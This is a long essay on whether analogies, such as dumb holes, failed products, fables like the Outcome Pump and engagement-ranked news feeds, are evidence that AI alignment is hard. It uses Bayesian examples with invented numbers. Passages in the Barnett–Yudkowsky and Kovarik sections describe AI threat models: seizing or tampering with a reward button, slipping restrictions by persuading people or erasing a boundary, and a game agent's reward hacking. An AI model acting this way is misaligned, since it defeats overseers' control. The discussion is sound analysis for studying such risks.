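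In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying sound in a moving fluid instead. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) describes a simple version in a bathtub with a loudspeaker under the drain. If the water runs down the drain faster than sound can travel up through it, no sound escapes, much as no light escapes from a black hole. Physicists call this a dumb hole, "dumb" meaning "mute". Under the right conditions, the equations for sound in the fluid have the same form as those for light near a black hole, and Hawking's calculation then predicts that the dumb hole will give off faint sound radiation.

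In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported evidence of this in a cloud of atoms close to absolute zero. He inferred the radiation from a quantum link he measured between pairs of sound particles on opposite sides of the horizon, the boundary that sound cannot cross. He could measure this link because an experimenter can reach both sides of a dumb hole's horizon, which nobody could do with a black hole.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017) argued in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that such experiments could confirm Hawking's prediction about real black holes, but that matching equations were not enough. Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to waves so short that physicists expect their theory of space and time to fail there. The calculation for fluids similarly traces the sound back to waves shorter than the gaps between molecules, where the fluid is no longer smooth. Theoretical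 work by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold suggests that, under certain conditions, these fine details hardly affect the radiation in either case. Dardashti and colleagues thought that if experimenters also found the effect in several very different materials, this would support the idea that the details don't matter, and so support Hawking's prediction. They added that physicists had not yet met these conditions.

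In a companion paper, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, worked this out in Bayesian terms. They introduced a shared assumption, *X*, that the fine details do not matter. They proved that a positive result in the laboratory raises the probability that Hawking's model fits black holes if three things hold:

- *X* is neither certain nor impossible.
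- *X*, if true, makes both the model of the fluid and the model of the black hole more probable.
- The result is evidence for the model of the fluid.

Unless something like *X* links the two, the result does not change the probability for black holes, even if the equations match perfectly. They also found, under further assumptions, that experimenters learn less about black holes from a fluid whose physics they already understand well. The same reasoning counts against the thermostat analogy, because engineers completely understand a thermostat's circuit.

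Crowther and colleagues object that the argument begs the question. Nobody has checked whether Hawking's model describes real black holes, which is why physicists wanted the experiments. They think the experiments can confirm only that anything the model describes will radiate, and that no observation of a fluid can show whether the model describes black holes. The Bayesian version requires only that *X* make the model of black holes slightly more probable. They think even this link needs a justification, since with enough laboratory work it would let physicists become more and more confident about black holes without ever observing one.

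They compare this with a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that anything organised in the right way is conscious, so even the population of China could be conscious if its members interacted in that way. A dualist thinks this is almost certainly false. Suppose the two observe thousands of people and treat each one as a little more evidence for the functionalist's principle. The dualist will object that observing individual people, however many, teaches them nothing about China, because the question was whether the principle also applies to a whole population.

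Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, agree with much of this criticism but think it would rule out too much evidence. When Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from their shadows, nobody had properly established that light travels in straight lines there, yet his observations were surely some evidence. However, they think finding the effect in many different fluids adds little by itself, because everyone already knows that black holes differ from all of them.

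They see a more modest use for dumb holes. A real fluid consists of atoms, so the equations for a smooth fluid fail at very short distances, as the equations for space and time presumably do. If the sound radiation appears anyway, the failure at short distances becomes a weaker reason to doubt Hawking's prediction, although the experiment cannot show that black holes radiate.

Nappo and Cangiotti seem to be right, and their position also applies to everyday analogies. An analogy with a product can weaken a particular objection to the claim that alignment is hard, such as the belief that a machine in perfect working order must be doing what its owner wants. To do more, the analogy needs a counterpart to *X*, a general claim that would make failures more probable both in the product and in AI. One such claim might be that processes that correct errors only in a measured quantity usually miss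 what people want.

People can check whether such a claim applies to present training methods, because developers wrote the training procedure. Crowther and colleagues' objection is much stronger for systems far more capable than today's. Someone who expects those systems to understand and follow their designers' intentions doubts that the general claim applies to them, and another example of a failed product does not address that doubt.

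### An advocate who searches first

Even if a suitable general claim links products to AI, it matters how the product was chosen. The civil servant drew hers at random, but in most arguments an advocate chooses the example. Critics complain that advocates do this in comparisons with AI too.

Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that an advocate looks into five products and tells the civil servant only that at least one of them failed. If alignment is hard, the chance that all five worked is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 0.01, so the chance of at least one failure is about 0.99. If alignment is not hard, the chance that all five worked is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17, so the chance of at least one failure is about 0.83. The advocate would probably have had a failure to report either way. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.83, or about 1.19, which raises the civil servant's probability that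 alignment is hard from 20 per cent to about 23 per cent.

| Products searched | Chance of at least one failure if alignment is hard | The same chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 20% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

If an advocate can choose from fifty products, his report that one of them failed is practically worthless as evidence that alignment is hard, even though it is true. Naming the product and describing the failure in detail doesn't help if he would have done the same with whichever product had failed. An opponent who searched the same fifty products would be just as certain to find one that worked.

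The civil servant usually won't know how many products the advocate considered, and the advocate may not know either. He may have thought of one product after another until he found one that supported his point. Because there are so many products, she should assume he had plenty to choose from unless he can say how he chose his example.

### Several analogies with one mechanism

An advocate who worries that one example is too few may offer five. If the civil servant treats them as five independent random draws that all failed, she will multiply five ratios of 2 together to get 32, and her probability will rise from 20 per cent to 89 per cent.

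Counting each product's failure as separate evidence would be a mistake if the products are near copies of each other. Suppose two video apps run the same recommendation software, so that whenever one fails the other does too. Once the first failure is known, the second is certain whether or not alignment is hard. The second failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability that alignment is hard.

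The mistake is harder to see when the products are separate but are relevant to AI only through the same general claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the civil servant gives a 50 per cent chance to the claim that things people build to a measurable target usually miss what people want. She thinks alignment has only a 30 per cent chance of being hard if the claim is true, because AI developers may have remedies that other manufacturers lack, and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Overall, she still gives alignment a 20 per cent chance of being hard. Each product now has a 60 per cent chance of failing if the claim is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false.

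One random failure now raises her probability that alignment is hard only to 23 per cent. A second raises it to 26 per cent, and after five it is 29 per cent. No number of failures can raise it above 30 per cent, because they are evidence only for the general claim, and she gives alignment only a 30 per cent chance of being hard even if that claim is true. The earlier calculation reached 33 per cent after one failure because it assumed that how often products fail depends directly on whether alignment is hard.

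Dardashti and colleagues proved that confirmation from dumb holes has a ceiling of this kind. If *x* is the prior probability of the shared assumption, and the target claim has probability *m*₁ when the assumption is true and *m*₀ when it is false, then experiments on any number of sources can raise the probability of the target claim by at most (1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀). For the civil servant this is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. Thébault had expected confirmation to grow very quickly as experimenters added new materials. It does in some of the cases Dardashti and colleagues calculated, where three or four successful experiments are enough to get close to the ceiling and further experiments add almost nothing.

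So a person who is already convinced that measurable targets often mislead should not become more worried about AI when she hears of another company or app where this happened. She could learn more from evidence about whether AI developers have better remedies than other manufacturers, since that would change the 30 per cent itself. An analogy based on a different mechanism, such as an organisation's resistance to correction, could also add something, because it has its own ceiling.

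### Counting every case

The advocate who searched five products could have helped the civil servant much more by reporting how many of them failed. Under the civil servant's original assumptions, and if products fail independently, each failure multiplies her odds that alignment is hard by 2, and each success multiplies them by 4/7.

| Failures among five products | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
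|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 9.1 | 70% |
| 5 | 32 | 89% |

"At least one failed" is true in every row of the table except the first. If exactly one product failed, the full count should lower her probability that alignment is hard from 20 per cent to 5. The advocate's search would then have produced good evidence against his conclusion, which he could present as evidence for it. Searching more products makes his selective report less informative but a full count more informative. Among fifty products, she would expect about thirty failures if alignment is hard and fifteen if it is not, so a full count would make the two cases easy to tell apart.

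If products are evidence about AI only through the general claim about measurable targets, even a perfect survey of every product ever made would leave her probability that alignment is hard between 10 and 30 per cent. But she would learn from the survey whether the general claim is true, which she cannot learn from a handful of chosen examples.

She would still have to decide which products to count. A list full of kettles and ballpoint pens will contain few failures of the relevant kind, because nobody repeatedly adjusts a pen to raise a score, while a list of products that newspapers have exposed will contain almost only such failures. The most useful reference class would probably be systems that people repeatedly adjust to improve a measured result, since those most resemble AI training. She should also settle the list, and what counts as a failure, before she looks at any results, so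 that she can't choose the list to suit her conclusion, as the advocate did with his product.

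## What can an invented story show?

The most famous comparisons in this debate are invented stories, so they can't go on the civil servant's list of products. In them, a king turns his dinner into gold, a broom floods a house, and a flock of sparrows goes looking for an owl. People who retell these stories know they are fables, but often use them in serious arguments about AI.

### Four stories and the claims behind them

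King Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold. Dionysus agrees, and then Midas can't eat, because his food turns to gold too. People usually tell the story to show that getting exactly what you asked for can be a disaster, since nobody who makes a wish mentions everything they take for granted.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the sorcerer's apprentice to make two claims. The first was that machines can work too fast for people to stop them in time. In the story, the boy's master comes home just before the broom drowns the boy. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learns that he should have stopped it six months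 earlier.

He then listed the same story among tales in which magic is "literal-minded", along with "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it from a factory as consolation for his son's death in the machinery. Here Wiener's claim was about instructions. He wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This problem is separate from the broom's speed, since a broom that took its orders just as literally but fetched one bucket an hour would have left the boy plenty of time to find the spell.

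The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with an unfinished fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide that an owl would be a useful helper, and most of them fly off to look for an owl's egg. One sparrow asks whether they should learn how to tame an owl first, but the others think that finding an egg will be hard enough. The few who stay behind try to work out how to tame owls without having one to practise on. Bostrom claims that people should learn to control a powerful helper before they acquire one, even though this is difficult to do in advance. He doesn't need to explain why an owl is dangerous to sparrows, because his readers already know. But the fable depends on AI resembling an owl in this respect, which people disagree about.

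The most elaborate of the four is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Someone who sets it to "heads" and flips a coin will see heads, because if the coin had landed tails, the device would have reset time.

The pump's user is in a wheelchair, and their elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump does not understand English, so the user holds up a photograph of her for its scanners and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button, and its settings strongly disfavour any future in which someone presses it. A burning beam crushes the user as they reach for the button.

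The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky lists other things the user cares about, such as whether the rescue traumatises her and whether the family dog dies. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", meaning that what people want is too complex for a short specification to capture.

### The author chose the ending

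In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god takes pity on the king and lets him wash away his golden touch in a river. Aristotle mentions Midas as an example of someone who could have great wealth and still die of hunger. Nathaniel Hawthorne, retelling the story for children in the 1850s, added a daughter who turns to gold when Midas kisses her. The versions differ because each writer chose what suited his purpose, not because the same wish was observed to have different results.

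An author can write a disastrous ending just as easily whether alignment is hard or easy, so the ending has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way. An advocate who searches real products for an analogy at least has to find one that failed.

Yudkowsky describes the Outcome Pump in enough detail to show how much freedom he had. The chance of each future is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the probability that the pump does not reset time after it. In one of his examples, the pump has a 99 per cent chance of resetting time after heads and a 1 per cent chance after tails, which turns even odds into odds of 99 to 1 for tails.

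Suppose, with invented numbers, that firefighters have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother 50 metres from the centre of the building, and that there is a 1 in a million chance of an explosion that throws her 100 metres. Without the pump, the rescue is 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the pump is twice as likely to keep a future in which she ends up twice as far away, the rescue is still 5,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if the pump is more than 10,000 times as likely to keep a future with the greater distance.

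Yudkowsky doesn't give these settings, so the explosion doesn't follow from his description of the device. In the comments, some readers doubted that the building would blow up unless it already contained something explosive. Another reader guessed that something close to Yudkowsky's ending would happen, but couldn't prove it.

The story's calculation is more informative than its ending. Whether a bizarre solution beats an ordinary one depends on how strongly the process favours a higher score and how improbable the bizarre solution was to begin with. Researchers can investigate both for a real AI system, but they can't learn either from the story.

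### What a story can still do

A story can show that a description is coherent. The Outcome Pump has no mind, it does exactly what its user set it to do, and it kills the person it was supposed to save. This description contains no contradiction, so a machine doesn't, in principle, have to be malicious or broken to harm its owner. Andreessen argued that AI has no wants because it is not alive. The pump is not alive and has no wants either, so he needs a further reason to conclude that AI is safe.

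An invented story works only against claims that something is impossible in principle. Even then, the pump's time machine may well be physically impossible, and readers can enjoy a story about time travel without noticing that it contradicts itself. If someone thinks such a machine is conceivable but that engineers will never build one like it, the story gives them no reason to change their mind.

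Stories can also expose assumptions. "Get my mother out of the building" sounds like a safe request because the person making it would never consider blowing the building up. Yudkowsky supports this point with a real case. Some biologists had expected animals to evolve restraint in breeding if natural selection favoured small groups. When experimenters imposed this kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism instead, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. Unlike the burning building story, the experiment is evidence about selection, because the experimenters did not choose the result and could have found restraint.

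Finally, a story can suggest an experiment. After hearing about the broom, someone can give a real system a similar job and see whether it stops. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, predicted that AI systems of the near future would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks. Unlike the invented flood, this prediction can be tested against what real systems do.

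### Economic models as fables

Economists have argued about invented cases for decades, because many of their models describe people and markets that do not exist. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright compares these models with fables and parables. A fable, in her sense, includes its moral. In one she takes from the writer Gotthold Lessing, a marten eats a grouse, a fox kills the marten and a wolf kills the fox, and the moral is that the weaker are always prey to the stronger. The audience of a parable has to work out the moral, often with help from outside the story. Cartwright thinks many economic models are more like parables, because economists cannot tell from the model alone which general lesson to take from it.

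Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler gave a more favourable account in "Economic Models as Analogies" (2014). They describe a model as a "theoretical case". An economist with a new problem can compare it with past events, laboratory experiments and models, and learn from whichever are similar enough. A model can therefore be useful even though its assumptions are false, just as a past recession can be useful even though no two recessions are the same.

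On this account an economist may consider a model alongside real cases, so it seems the Outcome Pump may be considered too. But a model's outcome usually has to be worked out from its rules, whereas a fable's writer can simply choose the ending. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling studied segregated housing by placing two kinds of coin on a grid and moving any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when a coin could stay if only about a third of its neighbours matched it, the coins ended up mostly in separate clusters. Schelling chose the rule, but he had to move the coins to find out what it led to, and anyone can repeat the exercise. It shows that neighbourhoods can become segregated without people wanting them to be.

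Yudkowsky chose both the device and what it did. His story can show that a certain outcome is conceivable, but unlike Schelling's model, it does not show what follows from a set of assumptions. Neither shows how often things go wrong in the real world. To find out how many cities became segregated in the way Schelling's coins did, economists have to study cities.

### What was the Outcome Pump about?

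The Outcome Pump turned out to be a parable in Cartwright's sense, because people who know the story well disagree about its moral. The disagreement became important once chatbots began giving sensible answers to questions about right and wrong.

In October 2023 Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, should now think alignment easier than they once had. All three were associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute is now called. Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing three achievements:

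- An AI system understands what people value.
- Developers have a function they can consult, which reliably tells them how good any outcome is. Barnett calls the problem of producing one "value identification".
- An AI system is motivated to bring about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected very capable systems to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4, then a leading language model, was motivated to promote them. A system that understands values might still lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what its users meant. He expected that such a model could soon serve as the function, because developers would be able to ask it about any outcome and get a judgement about as good as an average person's.

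Barnett argued that MIRI had portrayed this as hard. One of his examples was the Outcome Pump, because its user fails to write down everything they care about. He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the broom from Disney's *Fantasia* and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first problem Soares identified was that Mickey Mouse left other things he cared about out of his instructions.

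Replying under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never since 1996 expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what a system prefers, rather than what it can predict. In a note added to the original story in May 2024, he wrote that it was about the complexity of human values, not literally about AI, and that this complexity matters because it determines how much developers have to get an AI to want. Barnett protested that he had never accused MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand people, and had said so repeatedly.

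The pump in Yudkowsky's story understands nothing, so the story can't be about how well machines understand people. Yudkowsky also stipulated that the pump reliably brings about whatever its user enters, so the story can't illustrate the difficulty of getting a machine to act on the right values. It covers only how much the user would have to enter, and Barnett does not dispute that this is a great deal. To reach a conclusion about AI, Yudkowsky and Barnett each have to add a premise.

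Yudkowsky adds that nobody knows how to get an AI to aim at anything in particular. A commenter under Yudkowsky's story spelled out an argument of this kind: human values are complex, developers can't steer a system towards them, and a system is unlikely to arrive at something so complex by chance. Another commenter objected that complexity hardly matters to this argument. If a set of values takes *N* bits to specify, a specification of that length picked at random has a 1 in 2^*N* chance of being the right one. For only 20 bits, this is about one in a million. A system that nobody could steer would therefore probably miss even quite simple values. Complexity matters most if developers have enough control to instil a simple goal but not a complex one.

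Barnett added that developers no longer have to write the complex part. If a language model can judge outcomes, they only need to get an AI to care about the model's verdicts, and "whatever this model approves of" is easy to specify. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can attach such a judging function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If a person gives the verdicts by pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett was more optimistic that people could keep control of the judging, partly because evaluating work is often easier than doing it.

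One commenter under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* wrote that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower and less intelligent than the AI and would know little about the decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI itself. Vojtech Kovarik, a researcher on AI risk, conceded more than Barnett had asked for, saying he thought current language models do care about people's preferences. He thought the real problem was to make powerful systems care in a way that would survive much stronger optimisation.

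Barnett seems right about the problem the pump's user faced. With GPT-4, the user could at least have asked whether maximising the distance from the building was a good idea. Anyone who had expected such an adviser to arrive only when it was too late to use it should now be somewhat more hopeful. Barnett quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early. But having such an adviser doesn't show that an AI would act on the advice, or that the advice would remain good if a much more capable system searched for outcomes that the adviser overrated.

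Other people have drawn further morals from the same story. The summary of Rational Animations' animated version, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), mentions both the difficulty of specifying values and humanity's ignorance of how to make AIs follow complex goals. The second point has no counterpart in the story, because the machine in it always follows its settings. A reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible that the story was not a parable about AI, whatever the story's author now said.

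Barnett called the story a parable without a clear thesis, and said it therefore could not really be wrong. That also means it cannot support a conclusion about AI. A fable can be read as making different claims, so anyone who uses one in an argument has to state which claim they mean. For example, GPT-4's good answers are strong evidence against "AI systems will lack common sense" and some evidence against "developers will have no usable description of what people want", but much weaker evidence against "developers will not be able to make a very capable system act on that description".

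### Testing the Outcome Pump as a model

Once someone has stated the claim, they can check whether the story contains what an argument for it depends on. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) proposes a way to do this for simplified models. It begins with an invented dispute about a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will reach the moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points at where the moon is now and is too slow to get there before the moon moves. A model can help them evaluate Bob's argument even if it is inaccurate in many ways, but not if the moon stands still in it.

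They apply this approach to the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. This is a drastic variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but they give one argument for it. The argument is that people will specify their values imperfectly, and an imperfect goal will give a system reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources. People depend on those surroundings, so enough of this would kill everyone. The last step is that a powerful enough system would get around any restrictions. To illustrate it, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade a person to act for it, build a helper outside the circle or rub out the chalk.

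A model must meet one condition for each step of the argument, plus two general conditions, to be informative about the argument. The Outcome Pump meets four of the six.

| Condition | The Outcome Pump |
|---|---|
| The things people care about are not ready-made labels, such as an action called "harm" | Met: the user has a photograph and a distance, but no setting for "safe" |
| The system can alter or dismantle almost anything | Met: the building itself comes apart |
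| Human extinction is a possible outcome | Met: the story takes place in a world of mortal people, and Yudkowsky mentions nuclear weapons |
| The system has some way around restrictions | Met: the beam falls before the user can press the Regret Button |
| Someone designed or chose the model mainly for its accuracy | Not met, if the subject is AI |
| Experts could find the best strategies and prove that they are close to the best | Not met |

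The accuracy condition is fairly lenient, because it requires only a serious attempt at accuracy. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of chess, which is a good model of the game itself but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms, since nobody designed it to represent one accurately. Yudkowsky says the Outcome Pump is not about AI, so it fails as a model of AI for the same reason. It does better as a model of what short wishes leave out, which he says is its intended subject.

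The last condition is less strict. A model that fails only this one can't support rigorous proofs, but researchers may still be able to run experiments in it. Nobody can run an experiment with the Outcome Pump, and readers could not agree on whether the building would explode.

The story easily meets the conditions that many simple computer environments fail, because when Yudkowsky mentions a building, readers supply the walls, the gas and the neighbours from what they know of the real world. But nothing in this imagined world limits what he can make happen next. Computer games have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Coast Runners, a boat-racing game, is far too simple to represent human extinction. But an AI system playing it found a trick that its designers had not foreseen, which involved going round in circles. People who studied the system learned something from the trick because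 nobody had scripted it.

Meeting all the conditions would not guarantee that a model was informative, and each one makes the model more complicated. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that a rigorous theoretical test of the whole argument may be extremely difficult, while a direct test might require building the systems people worry about. They think it is more promising to divide the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. For example, a model of whether developers can specify what people want would not need to include human extinction.

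## Do news feeds, companies and emissions tests fail in the way AI might?

News feeds, companies and emissions tests are real examples, and nobody invented their outcomes to make a point about AI. But people in the debate chose which examples to discuss, and they chose famous failures, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such systems fail. They could still be good evidence of why systems fail, if the same cause operates in AI.

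### Goodhart's law

People usually attribute these failures to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, made the narrower observation that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The popular form of Goodhart's law covers almost any disappointment with a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the law more precise by distinguishing four ways a measure can diverge from a goal.

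The simplest kind is regressional. A measure usually reflects the thing people care about plus some error, so picking the highest scores also favors lucky errors. Suppose an employer gives applicants a test on which differences in luck are as large as differences in ability, and both follow a bell curve. Applicants who score 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points above average in ability. The employer still does better by hiring the top scorers than by hiring at random, but they will typically be less able than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant think this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, and gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. An employer who knows how noisy the test is can use Bayes' theorem to discount the scores.

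Extremal failures are harder to anticipate. They happen when the search for high scores leads to conditions unlike those in which people checked the measure. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the relationship near the ground and used it to find the windiest altitude would get the wrong answer, even though the relationship held everywhere they had tested it.

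In causal failures, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering the records, without teaching them anything. This can also happen without dishonesty, as when a planner uses an accurate map of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

In an adversarial failure, someone else with their own aims responds to the measure. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this event only "supposed", so it may be another fable.

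Some of these failures are much worse than others. The employer's test is only disappointing, while the cobra reward supposedly left more cobras than before. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when pushing a measure further doesn't help the true goal, and strong when it does harm. They proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. Harm is more likely when the differences are long-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous, as with mistakes in valuing new companies. Mistakes in measuring people's heights, by contrast, are almost never enormous.

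Manheim and Garrabrant expect Goodhart effects to be especially important in AI, because their size depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result shows that the effects also depend on the errors in the measure. To predict whether an AI system trained on an imperfect measure will be a little disappointing or actively harmful, someone has to find out what those errors look like.

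### The news feed

A social media platform has far more posts than anyone can read, so the company has to choose which ones to show. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that the company earns its money from advertising and therefore wants users to be entertained and stay longer, but that this aim doesn't tell a computer which post to show next. Engineers usually have the computer predict engagement instead, such as clicks, likes and replies. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it.

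Engagement is a poor proxy for what users value if they react most to posts they would rather not see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this was happening on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. For each user, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They needed this comparison because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets however the platform sorts them.

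The participants then judged both sets of tweets, shuffled together. They said how angry or partisan each tweet was, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how much the ranked tweets' average ratings differed from those of the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings varied. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 means the average ranked tweet scored higher than about 59 per cent of the recent ones.

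| What participants judged | Ranked tweets compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

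The last two rows are the most relevant to alignment. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked ones, so engagement was a usable proxy, though not a very good one. For political tweets, optimising for engagement gave people less of what they said they wanted than simply showing them the newest tweets.

What people say they want is a proxy too. Economists often trust behaviour more than surveys, because people may give answers they think sound respectable. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked the same twenty or so tweets by participants' stated wishes. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study recorded their feeds at only one point in time.

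Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap and a possible cause in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values the users said they held. On a scale from −1 (a perfect mismatch) to 1 (a perfect match), the average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the users had chosen to follow. It was −0.15 for the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts.

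Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. The posts that people liked and shared mostly matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and among Democrats there was a slight mismatch. People often reply to a post because they object to it. X reportedly gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argued with an objectionable post could expect to see more posts like it. Nobody has tested this explanation with an experiment. The evidence on users' own engagement comes from only 149 people, and replies made up just 6.8 per cent of that engagement. In a repeat of the study, the posts Democrats replied to again showed a mismatch with their values, but those Republicans replied to showed a very slight match.

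If the explanation is right, much of the fault lies in a weight that engineers chose and could change, which is an important difference between a feed and the worrying cases in AI. The feed's software learns to predict replies and likes, but people decide how much each should count, and anyone with access to the code can read their decision. In the earlier example, nobody decided that the drone should look for hats, and that aim wasn't written down anywhere inside it.

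#### What the feed does to people

An audit can show what a feed displays, but an experiment is needed to find out how the feed changes people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in the summer of 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active users in the United States to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

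People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions on policy and current events moved in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. But the party they identified with did not change significantly, and neither did how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, found no detectable political effects from switching the ranking off.

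Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching a feed off may reveal so little. In their experiment, people who left the ranked feed did not shift back towards liberal opinions. The ranking seems to have led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left it. So even when people can switch a system off at once, some of its effects may last.

The experiment could not show whether X's owner would have minded the change in opinion, so the change is only weak evidence that the ranking failed. The experiment also counts against a simple story in which the feed makes people angry and their anger drives the parties apart. Milli and colleagues found that individual tweets from the ranked feed made readers feel worse about the other side, but seven weeks of the ranked feed had no detectable effect on how people felt about the other side in general.

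#### Whose intentions?

Twitter's ranking may not have been misaligned, because its designers may have got what they wanted. In the company's own trials, people spent more time on the platform when it ranked tweets by engagement. If the aim was to keep people there and show them advertisements, the ranking worked, although it disappointed users.

News feeds can cause two kinds of harm that are easy to confuse. A company may want to show people posts they value, use engagement to find them, and not realise that it is promoting posts they dislike. That harm comes from optimising a proxy, and something similar could happen to an AI developer. Or the company may learn what the ranking does and accept the harm because the ranking is profitable. The same feed can move from the first kind of harm to the second if an audit shows managers what the ranking does and they keep it anyway.

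Neither Milli and colleagues nor Epstein and colleagues could tell these apart, because they studied posts and users rather than what managers knew. The difference matters most for the claim that misalignment is hard to correct. If a harm lasts because a company profits from it, its persistence is evidence about the company's incentives, but very little evidence about whether engineers could remove the harm if they tried.

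Researchers outside the companies have tried reordering feeds, with some success. The experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension that intercepted posts on their way from X to the user. Software then picked out the political posts and reordered the feed by how much partisan hostility they contained. This changed how people felt about the two parties. Milli and colleagues add that moving hostile posts down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

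*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative treatments on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people who kept the extension installed for at least a week. Its full title reports reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement".

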